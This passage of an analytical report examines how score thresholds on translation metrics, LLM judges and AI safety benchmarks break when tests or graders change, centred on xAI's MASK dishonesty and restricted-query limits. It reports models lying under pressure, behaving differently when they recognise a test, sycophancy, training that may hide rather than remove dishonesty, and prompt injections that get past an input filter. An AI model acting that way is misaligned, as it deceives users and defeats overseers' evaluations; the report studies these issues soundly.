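| Software package, from version 1.1.2 to 2.2.2 | Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| Numerical precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit | English to German | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Numerical precision, from 32-bit to 8-bit | English to German | 0.822 | 0.852 |
| Output in Russian instead of Ukrainian | English to Ukrainian | 0.832 | 0.807 |
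| Output in Chinese instead of Ukrainian | English to Ukrainian | 0.832 | 0.540 |

The software update alone raised the Chinese-to-English score by 0.008, more than the 0.0056 that a team might require of a new system. Halving the precision to 16 bits did no harm and made scoring faster on a graphics processor. Reducing it to 8 bits raised the scores but made the ranking unreliable, with pairwise accuracy for English to German falling from 88.5% to 38.5%. That is worse than guessing, so adjusting the cut-off could not have fixed the ranking.

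Problems in the input can be harder to notice. A system that answers in Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian has failed completely, but its score drops by only 0.025. In most translation directions, roughly one real translation in 400 scored lower than an empty output for the same source sentence. The researchers recommend setting the score to zero for empty output and for output in the wrong language before computing the average. They also found that replacing the reference translations with paraphrases lowered COMET scores sharply but left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, so a cut-off would have to change with the references.

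Many published scores lack the details needed to check for such problems. Of 417 papers the researchers examined, 50 reported COMET scores without naming the model. Their tool, sacreCOMET, produces a short signature that records the Python and COMET package versions, the numerical precision and the model name. The signature does not cover the test set, the references or the treatment of empty output, so a team that relies on a threshold should record those too.

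### Systems tuned on the metric that grades them

Even with an identical set-up, a higher score can mislead if the metric helped to produce the translations. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. Interference can be indirect, as when a developer uses the metric to choose training data, or direct, when the system uses it to choose its final output.

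A common method of the second kind is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system produces several candidate translations, compares each candidate with the others by means of a metric, and outputs the one with the highest average score. Pombal and colleagues applied it to Tower, a translation model from Unbabel, with 20 candidates per sentence. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET had the following effect on the average scores, with the learned metrics multiplied by 100:

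| Metric | Ordinary output | Output chosen with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, 2022 model | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

According to the conversion table, a COMET gain of 1.16 points would mean that raters prefer the new output more than 90% of the time. The researchers think this figure is probably too high, because the table comes mostly from systems that did not use a metric to select their output. In the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower that selected its output with COMET ranked first on all eleven language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human raters.

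BLEU and chrF measure only overlap with a reference, so their fall does not prove that the translations got worse. The output chosen with COMET scored slightly higher than the ordinary output on two other learned metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, but these were trained on similar data and may share COMET's biases. When the researchers chose translations with BLEURT instead, the COMET scores of individual sentences were also distorted, though less strongly. Switching to a related metric for the final test is therefore not enough to avoid this distortion.

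Using an LLM judge, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese-to-English translations also raised the judge's own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Indirect interference seems milder. The researchers used different metrics to select training data from a pool of 10 million examples, then trained a small model on each selection. These models scored higher than one trained on a random selection on nearly all metrics, including BLEU, so the improvement was probably real. But on each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric, which makes it hard to tell which selection was best.

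Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that were not selected with a metric. It then predicts the COMET score that the suspect system's translations would normally get, and this prediction replaces the inflated score. The method needs no human ratings, but the evaluator must know which metric interfered.

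The gains from correcting scores are small so far. On the 2024 competition data, the researchers measured agreement with human rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that also accounts for the confidence in each ranking. MintAdjust reached 0.8278 and plain COMET 0.8277. Among high-quality systems, MintAdjust reached 0.685 and COMET 0.678. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more systems reached 0.866, but the researchers found it by comparing many variants on the same data. A release team should therefore not count on a corrected score to settle a close decision about a system tuned on its own grader, where human ratings are safer.

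### What newer metrics change

Newer metrics still need this kind of work. Lavie and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at grading whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual sentences. A company that wants to send doubtful sentences to a human translator can't use those older metrics, because it has no reference translation for new text. They also found that automated graders still perform inconsistently across very different languages.

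The thresholds from 2024 do not cover the newest metrics, such as MetricX-25 by Juraska and colleagues. A team that adopts one of these metrics cannot reuse COMET's threshold of 0.0056. It has to collect pairs of systems that people have compared and find out how large a score difference on the new metric corresponds to the level of agreement with human judgments it wants.

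## Score thresholds in release and safety policies

Translation teams can often avoid an absolute cut-off by comparing a new system with the old one. Comparison works less well for catastrophic risks, because a series of models, each only slightly riskier than the last, can end in one that nobody should release. Some AI developers have therefore written fixed limits on evaluation scores into their safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. Legislation now refers to these policies (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025), so their wording also matters outside the companies.

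An automatic score can play three roles in a safety policy. It can be a condition of release, with a limit that a model must meet. It can be an alarm that triggers further testing but does not block release by itself. Or it can be one piece of evidence that people weigh with others when deciding. xAI, which develops the Grok models, moved from conditions of release to a broader judgement in less than a year, and its published documents show what happened to the numerical limits during that change.

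### xAI's two limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, sets two criteria for deploying a system. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure.

The framework fixes the two numbers and names the tests, but it leaves most of the measurement open:

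| | Restricted queries | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Fewer than 1 in 2 dishonest |
| Test set | Internal, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio | Public, with a link to the paper that introduced it |
| Grader | Not named | Not named |
| Prompts and settings | Not specified | Not specified |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | Unclear whether they count | Pressure to lie is part of the test |

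xAI did not commit to the procedure in the linked paper for MASK, though a reader could take it as the default. It also reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks. It wrote that it would balance various factors when deciding on deployment, and that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. The two criteria therefore seem less strict in the context of the whole document than they do alone.

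### How MASK produces a dishonesty rate

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know better is inaccurate, but it isn't lying. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions and a procedure with three steps:

1. The evaluators put the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, and record its response.
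2. They find out what the model believes by asking it in a separate, independent situation.
3. They compare the response with the belief.

Suppose a model is instructed to act as a carmaker's spokesperson, and a user asks whether the company has ever recalled a certain car. The model replies that the company hasn't. When asked neutrally in another conversation, the same model describes the recall. Its first reply contradicts its belief, so that reply counts as a lie.

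The dishonesty rate is then:

P(lie) = (questions with a consistent belief that the response explicitly contradicts) / (all questions)

The denominator includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief, although these can never count as lies. A model with unstable beliefs therefore gets a lower rate. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 700 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts 450 of them. Its dishonesty rate is 45%, so it passes. Another has consistent beliefs on 900 questions and contradicts 510. Its rate is 51%, so it fails, although it lied on only 57% of the questions where it held a belief, compared with 64% for the first model. Evasive replies don't count as lies either, because they don't explicitly contradict a belief.

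The rate depends on judgements about whether free-text replies contradict a belief, so it is not a physical measurement, even though it is a percentage. In large automatic tests, a language model usually makes these judgements. The rate can change with how the grader scores replies that are misleading but not false, or replies from a model that is plainly playing a part, like the spokesperson in the example. A stricter grader counts more lies in the same replies. A limit of 1 in 2 therefore applies to the model and the grader together, but xAI's cards for Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 do not name the grader for MASK.

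### How close the models came to the limit

xAI publishes a model card, a document with evaluation results, for most releases. The cards contain the following dishonesty rates, except that the figures for Grok 4 Fast come from a description in Microsoft's model catalogue, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*:

| Model | Date of xAI's card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
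| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

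When xAI set the limit at 1 in 2, its main model, Grok 4, already met it with seven points to spare. xAI has not explained why it chose that number.

Six days after the framework's date, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. The model was already available to users, and the card doesn't mention the limit.

According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), users can have the model skip its reasoning to get faster answers. The model scored below the limit with reasoning and well above it without. The framework does not state whether every available mode has to pass, so whether the release met the condition depends on how one reads "system".

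Grok 4.1 Thinking met the condition, but only just. At 49% of 1,000 questions, a grader that counted about ten more replies as lies would have put the model on the wrong side. Chance alone could do this too. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error is:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 46% to 52%, so the underlying rate may have been 50% or higher. A guard band, a margin below the limit sized to the measurement error, would have required a lower score. xAI did not comment on how close the result was. It wrote that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. The comparison is presumably with the same model before this training, since both versions of Grok 4.1 scored worse than Grok 4.

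### When the test changed

From 2026 the rates in the table fall steeply, but the test changed as well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the test set as "a modified version" of MASK without explaining how it was modified. The card compares Grok 4.20's rate of 27% with 43% for Grok 4 and concludes that the new model is significantly more honest. But xAI had also reported 43% for Grok 4 on the original test. It is unclear from the card whether the modification left Grok 4's rounded score unchanged or xAI compared results from two different tests.

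Training can lower such a rate without an equal gain in honesty. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a language model to judge undesirable behaviour during training and reduced the model's reward when the judge found any. If this judge misses the same kinds of dishonesty as the MASK grader, training can remove the kinds that both detect and leave the kinds that both miss. This would be another case of metric interference. xAI has published too little about the judge or the grader for outsiders to estimate the effect.

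The next change was to the grading. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (a trading name of xAI) reports results for MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on this version, about one-fortieth of Grok 4.20's rate.

There is a good case for the new rule. A model that speaks as a fictional spokesperson because its instructions call for one may not be deceiving anybody, and a test that counts this as lying measures something other than dishonesty. But the published figures don't show how much of the fall is due to the rule, because the cards include neither a score for Grok 4.5 under the old grading nor one for an earlier model under the new grading. The old limit of 1 in 2 would also have been much looser on the rectified test, since Grok 4.5 could have lied about 75 times as often before reaching it.

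xAI no longer used the rate as a condition by then. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI calls it a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate is 1.90%, after a correction that the company made five days after the card first appeared. With scores this low the correction hardly mattered. For Grok 4.1 Thinking, a correction of one point in the wrong direction could have shown that the company had released a model that missed its own limit.

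### The limit on restricted queries

The other condition, answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, is harder to check. The closest figures come from xAI's test of the input filter for Grok 4.1, a separate model that blocks dangerous questions before they reach Grok. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the testers added a prompt injection, text that tries to override the system's instructions, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions.

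Whether Grok 4.1 met the limit depends on two things that the framework leaves open. If only direct questions count, the filter alone was enough. If attacks count, its misses were up to four times the limit. However, a question that gets past the filter is not necessarily one that Grok answers, because the model can still refuse. The answer rate of the whole system is:

answer rate = (share that the filter misses) × (share of those that the model answers)

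Because 20% of the questions get through, the model would have to answer fewer than a quarter of those to keep the overall answer rate below 5%. The model refused most requests in a general test of harmful prompts. But xAI trains it to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, and a technical question about a pathogen may not show any intent. The published results don't give the overall answer rate.

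The choice of test set matters just as much. In the general test, which contains several thousand prompts in six languages, Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of harmful requests. The model would have failed if the limit had applied to this test. While running it, xAI also discovered that, for its earlier cards, it had mistakenly evaluated models only on the English prompts. It warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones. A limit on this score would have covered only English prompts for the earlier models but all six languages for Grok 4.1 Thinking, even if its wording had stayed the same.

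Later cards don't resolve the matter. The Grok 4.20 card states that the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but gives no rate. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 with all its safeguards refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries. The shares it did not refuse, 2.1% and 3.3%, are both below 1 in 20. Grok 4.6 refused 100% in both subjects. These rates come from the internal test sets Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem, and the cards do not explain how those sets relate to the benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio.

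### Criticism and xAI's reasons

The limit on MASK drew criticism almost at once. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk that a powerful system pursues goals its developers never intended. On this view, the choice of number hardly matters, because a model could score 5% on MASK and still be dangerous in the ways the framework is meant to prevent, while one that scores 60% might merely be too willing to follow instructions.

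The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong also objects to the release of Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had given several reasons for accepting the model's rate of 71.9%. Its safety training teaches the model to answer every query that does not express a clear intent to do something prohibited, which may raise the rate. xAI intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The post replies that the framework's limit has no exception for a model's capabilities or purpose, and asks why coding agents should be irrelevant to losing control of AI. It adds that xAI did not report whether the model met the limit on restricted queries.

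The reply about exceptions is convincing. If a coding model deserves a different limit, the framework could have included one. xAI's argument about use is also weaker than it first appears, since xAI acknowledges in the model card that customers can use the model for general chat. The company's position still has some merit, because it ran MASK outside the software in which coding agents normally work, and the result may not reflect much of the model's behaviour in its main use. That is a reason to doubt the test for this model, but it hardly seems to justify counting the condition as met.

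xAI itself has been frank about how little such tests can establish. In the August 2025 framework, it describes scenarios for losing control of AI as speculative and hard to specify, and it warns that a model which recognises a test may behave differently in it. These doubts support using more evidence than one benchmark. They do not explain why the framework made that benchmark the only numerical condition for this risk. xAI did measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the facts, and the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 23% for the Non-Thinking version. No limit applied to it.

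### How the numbers disappeared

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a revision of the policy dated December 30, repeats both limits word for word. It also repeats the plan to add thresholds for other benchmarks, but adds none.

In August, xAI focused on requests that carried a risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, it adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in a new California law, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The limit stayed at 1 in 20 even though the standard had become stricter, which suggests that xAI had never derived the limit from an amount of harm.

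xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, states no numerical limit on any evaluation score. Neither MASK nor the figure of 1 in 20 appears in it. The change therefore came between December 30, 2025 and June 30, 2026. It probably came after April 7, because the Grok 4.20 card of that date still refers to the 2025 framework.

The new version still requires evaluations before public release, but release no longer depends on their results alone. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each category of risk and includes "appropriate safety margins". It also checks the evaluation results against other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to break the safeguards. The final decision is an overall judgement that also takes into account how reliable the evaluation methods were. In the document, xAI does not define the tiers, give the size of the margins or explain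 why it removed the earlier limits.

Using judgement instead of a fixed limit has an advantage on a scale without a fixed unit. When the grading of MASK changed, the people making the judgement could take the change into account, while a fixed limit of 1 in 2 would have become almost impossible to exceed. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer tell when the company departs from its policy. Critics could object to the release of Grok Code Fast 1 because anyone could compare its score of 71.9% with the limit of 50%.

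In the card for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI states that the model scores below the safety thresholds in its framework on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model answered 67.4% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. In an earlier card, xAI reported that human experts scored 22.1% on this test. The June framework contains no threshold to compare with 67.4%, and the 2025 versions never set one for this kind of test. The company may have an unpublished threshold, but readers can't check that the score is below it.

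### Alarms and pieces of evidence

In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI also treats scores on two tests of general biological skill as "review triggers". One test asks the model to find the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol, and Grok 4.5 was right 87.0% of the time. The company believes such a score shows broad scientific competence but does not show that the model would help build a weapon. The card does not give the score that starts a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether this result, or Grok 4.6's 79.6% on the same test, called for one.

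Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents this version as a refinement of how the company assesses risk. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could cause severe harm. Under this policy, DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its evaluations to warn it before a model reaches such a level. A model that crosses an alert threshold needs a closer look, but it has not necessarily reached the critical level.

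Imprecision matters less in an alarm than in a release condition, provided that the alarm errs by going off too early. An early alarm makes the developer spend time and money on unnecessary tests, but if the alarm fails to go off, nobody looks further. Whether a strict or a lenient grader is more dangerous depends on what the score measures. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score sets off the alarm, so the risk is a grader that marks too severely and makes the model look weaker than it is. In a test of refusals, the risk is a lenient grader that overlooks harmful answers. A developer that moves to a new grader therefore can't assume that the stricter one is safer.

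Anthropic's system cards contain numerical limits on individual tests, which the company considers together with other evidence. Each limit sets a score for a particular set of tasks, but what that score means also depends on how the tasks are graded. When code checks whether a program works, the grader's strictness is hardly an issue, though the result can still change with the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available to the model. With an LLM judge, the meaning of the limit also depends on the judge and its rubric. Limits on capability indices, which combine many tests into a single number, depend on how the scale is fitted as well.

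OpenAI's system cards report safety scores labelled "not_unsafe", the share of a model's responses that a language model grader judges not to break OpenAI's content rules. Some of these scores come from production benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations that resemble real use. The label stays the same from card to card, but OpenAI notes that the values for earlier models may differ from those it published at launch. Such differences can arise because a company updated the earlier model, the test or the grader, or because responses vary from run to run.

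Publishing fresh values helps readers compare models, but whether a model meets a threshold can depend on whether the developer uses the fresh values or those published at launch. Suppose the old model scored 0.93 at launch and scores 0.90 when OpenAI retests it alongside a new model, which scores 0.91. If a new model must score at least as high as the old one, it passes against the fresh value and fails against the launch value. The fresh value is the fairer comparison if the test or the grader has become stricter. If the old model itself has got worse since launch, the launch value may be the better standard, because otherwise the requirement falls with every update.

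### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Much of the language in xAI's June 2026 framework comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as xAI acknowledges in its footnotes. The Code is voluntary and describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow its chapter on safety and security define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

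OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same structure, with tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. xAI's new framework covers the same four kinds of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for developers. It draws mainly on the Code, though METR cautions that the document may not fully comply with the Code.

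A developer could define a measurable tier without using a score on an automatic test, for example as the point at which a model enables untrained people to complete a laboratory task that normally requires an expert. A trial with human participants could measure that, and the definition would stay the same if the grader changed. Such trials are slow, however, so a developer that releases a new model every few months will usually want to use an automatic score instead. It then has to establish which score on the current test corresponds to the tier, and do so again whenever the test or its grader changes. xAI's limit of 1 in 2 on MASK was never based on a tier, so when the grading changed, xAI had no basis for working out a new limit.

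## What changes when the grader is replaced

When a team replaces a grader, it may only need to move its cut-off, or it may find that no cut-off on the new scale separates work as the old one did. The outcome depends on how the two graders differ. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that some new versions of LLM judges were more lenient than the ones they replaced, although users often expect them to be harsher. They also found that one new version had lost most of its ability to distinguish good work from bad.

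### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a grader with a short formula:

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the grader's assessments of one item on separate criteria, such as the soundness and novelty of a research proposal. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w · z is the weighted sum. The offset b raises or lowers this sum by the same amount for every item, so it represents the grader's severity. The strictly increasing function g turns the result into the reported score, s.

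| Change | What moves | Effect on a fixed cut-off | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b | Too many or too few items pass | Move the cut-off |
| Order | w | Some items change sides wherever the cut-off is | Score all items again, or keep the old grader |
| Resolution | g becomes nearly flat | Almost everything passes or almost everything fails | Do not use the new grader in this form |

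If only b changes, the items stay in the same order. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off lies half a standard deviation above the mean, so that 31% of items pass. The team then adopts a grader that is more lenient by 0.3 standard deviations. The old cut-off is now only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, and 42% pass:

1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31

1 − Φ(0.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.42

If a new grader scores every item 0.3 standard deviations higher than the old one, raising the cut-off by the same amount restores every earlier decision. If the cut-off stays the same, more items pass, and the relative increase is larger when few items passed before. For normally distributed scores with a cut-off two standard deviations above the old mean, the pass share would nearly double, from 2.3% to 4.5%.

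A change in the weights is harder to repair. Suppose a grader weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 2 for novelty gets 6.2, and so does one with 5 and 9. Both pass a cut-off of 6. If the new version weights soundness at 0.4 and novelty at 0.6, the first proposal gets 4.4 and the second gets 7.4. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because it would have to turn 6.2 into both 4.4 and 7.4.

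Many replacements combine these changes. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a new classifier for harmful content and calibrated its scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category. The new scores were easier to interpret, but a website that blocked every text scoring above 0.4 on the old model could not assume that 0.4 meant the same on the new one. The new model was also more accurate, so it presumably ranked some texts in a different order too.

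When g becomes nearly flat, most items tie, and no cut-off can separate them. Whether this happens depends on the grader as well as the items. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the range from 1 to 10 when scoring mathematical solutions, while judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored the same solutions close to 10. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, one small judge scored the better of two responses higher in 16.9% of pairs and at least as high in 85.9%, so about 69% of the pairs were ties.

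A team can sometimes recover part of the lost detail. A language model computes a probability for each possible grade before it writes one, and *TrustJudge* (2025) shows how reporting only the most likely grade discards information. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It reports 7 for both, but the weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6. These averages form a new scale, so a team that adopts them has to choose its cut-off again.

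### Three replacements on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang compared the old and new versions of three openly available judges on 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals for soundness. The researchers ran fixed copies of the models, so no provider could change them during the study. They also preregistered their tests and methods of analysis for each stage before running it.

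Of the proposals, 48 formed an anchor set: 12 without known defects, 12 with known defects and 24 ordinary ones. The researchers then checked the results on a larger pool of 220 other proposals, or 300 for Mistral. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores:

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchor set | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
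| Shift on the larger pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed proposals, relative to the spread within each group. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two graders put all items in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

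The new Qwen judge was more lenient by nearly the same amount in both samples, so newer judges are not always harsher. Three replacements are too few to show what is typical.

Gemma's average shift on the larger pool was small enough to be due to chance, but it combined large shifts in opposite directions. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the top third. Moving the cut-off to offset the average shift would have corrected for a change that hardly any proposals had undergone.

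Zhang and Yang regard this reversal as evidence that the order changed. The reversal alone isn't conclusive, because merely stretching the old scale would also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones. A straight-line conversion provides better evidence. It can correct for stretching, but it reduced the spread of the score differences by only about 3%.

This change in order may well have been an improvement. The new Gemma judge agreed with the human reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35. If a team's standard is soundness as human reviewers see it, the team has little reason to preserve the old version's decisions and should use the human ratings to choose a new cut-off.

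Mistral's average shift is not very informative, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The researchers looked for a technical fault and found none. The judge wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and when they asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. It failed when it had to turn these assessments into a number.

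The collapse also depended on the task and the prompt. Paraphrasing the instructions restored some of the spread, but the scores still varied at least 42% less than the old version's. When the researchers used the same two models to review code, the new version gave no single score more than 31% of the time and still separated correct from faulty programs, but it was more lenient than the old version by 0.79 standard deviations. Test results for a replacement on one task therefore don't carry over to another.

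### How much of the change is noise

An LLM judge's ratings vary from run to run, so part of the top 30% would change even if the judge were not replaced. Zhang and Yang measured this by running every version a second time on the larger pool. With the two Qwen versions, 24% and 29% of the selection changed between runs, so most of the 37% turnover between versions looks like retest noise.

The researchers estimate that replacement added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates fit the table only for Qwen. Adding them to the average turnover within versions gives about 38%, 52% and 34%, but the table lists 37%, 39% and 59%. Different ways of breaking ties may explain the discrepancy, especially for Mistral, where 86% of pairs were tied. By these estimates, replacement changed the selection in all three cases, but the size of the effect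 is uncertain for Gemma and Mistral.

Rank agreement points the same way. For all three replacements, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than either agreed with itself:

| Rank agreement on the larger pool | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| New version with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Old version with new version | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

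The old Mistral judge was unreliable, so it would have been a poor basis for a cut-off even without the replacement. The new version's 0.76 doesn't indicate quality either, because a judge that nearly always gives the same score will give consistent scores when it is run again.

### What a conversion formula can recover

The simplest way to carry scores over is a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

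Zhang and Yang fitted a line with parameters γ and δ to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it reversed the gap and made it slightly larger. For Gemma, it made the gap more than 13 times as large.

The choice of anchors caused part of the Gemma failure. The old version had scored all of them between 6 and 8, a range too narrow for estimating a slope. The fitted slope was 2.5, and the line was very inaccurate for proposals outside that range. When the researchers instead fitted the line to random samples of 80 proposals from the larger pool, it met the requirement in 77% of samples for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma.

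A line that corrects the average may do little for individual items. For Qwen, a line fitted to the entire pool reduced the spread of the score differences by only about 7%. Much of the remaining spread was probably noise, because the differences between versions on the first run had a correlation of 0.25 with those on the second. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the remaining differences were real changes that a formula could not undo.

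Scoring some items again worked better. In a simulation for Qwen, the target was the top 30% that the new judge would choose if it scored everything. Selecting by the old scores gave a 78% overlap with that target. Converting the old scores and combining them with new scores for the anchors raised the overlap to 83%. Using 80 to 150 new scores and a statistical model to estimate the rest raised it to 90% to 94%. However, the selection with 83% overlap was closer to the best choice by human soundness ratings, so matching the new judge more closely did not mean choosing better proposals.

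Giving both versions the same background facts about the proposals' subjects closed only 0.06 standard deviations of the gap between their scores on average, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. This suggests that the gap did not arise simply because the newer versions knew more about those subjects. Supplying low-level facts is therefore not a substitute for setting a new cut-off.

### A test before the switch

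Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judges. The team scores a stratified anchor set, one that includes enough clean and flawed items, and asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new grader give more than half of the anchors the same score, or is the separation between clean and flawed ones below 0.30? If so, the team should not use it.
2. Is the rank agreement between the versions lower than each version's agreement with itself? If so, the team should score everything again with the new grader or keep the old one.
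3. Do the two versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the cut-off? If so, the team should calibrate the scores on the anchors.

The researchers set these triggers by convention and formalized them only after seeing data from the three replacements, so the test's fit to those replacements is weak evidence for it. In a check that left out each replacement in turn, any disagreement limit from 2% to 12% led to suitable actions for all three, so the results didn't depend on choosing exactly 10%. But a check on the same three cases can't show that the limit works elsewhere.

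The second question is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and Yang's conclusion that the Qwen replacement was mainly an origin change. Rank agreement fell below both retest figures for Qwen, so under the test the team would have to score everything again and would never reach the question about calibration.

Both descriptions seem partly right. Qwen's rank agreement was only about 0.08 below the average of its retest figures, compared with about 0.25 for Gemma. The researchers used another language model to compare the explanations behind scores that had moved by at least one point. The two versions had made essentially the same assessment but given it a different number in 46% of these cases for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, but they support the view that Qwen's change was closer to a simple shift.

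The test treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Two models will rarely order every item identically, and with enough data the team will detect even a slight difference. For a cut-off, it would be more useful to count the items near it that changed sides, after allowing for retest noise.

### Results on two new pairs

Zhang and Yang next tried the test on two pairs of judges that had played no part in setting the triggers. Both run on their providers' servers. For these trials they used three calls per anchor and version, or 288 in total for each pair:

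| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchor set | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed anchors | 3.52 to 3.11 | 1.78 to 2.12 |
| Decisions that differed at a cut-off of 6 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Recommended action | Calibrate | Calibrate |

To check the recommendation for the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang also scored the 220 other proposals. The new version was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and 32.7% of decisions differed, far more than on the anchors. Calibrating on the anchors helped, but 19.1% of decisions still differed. They did not repeat the check for DeepSeek.

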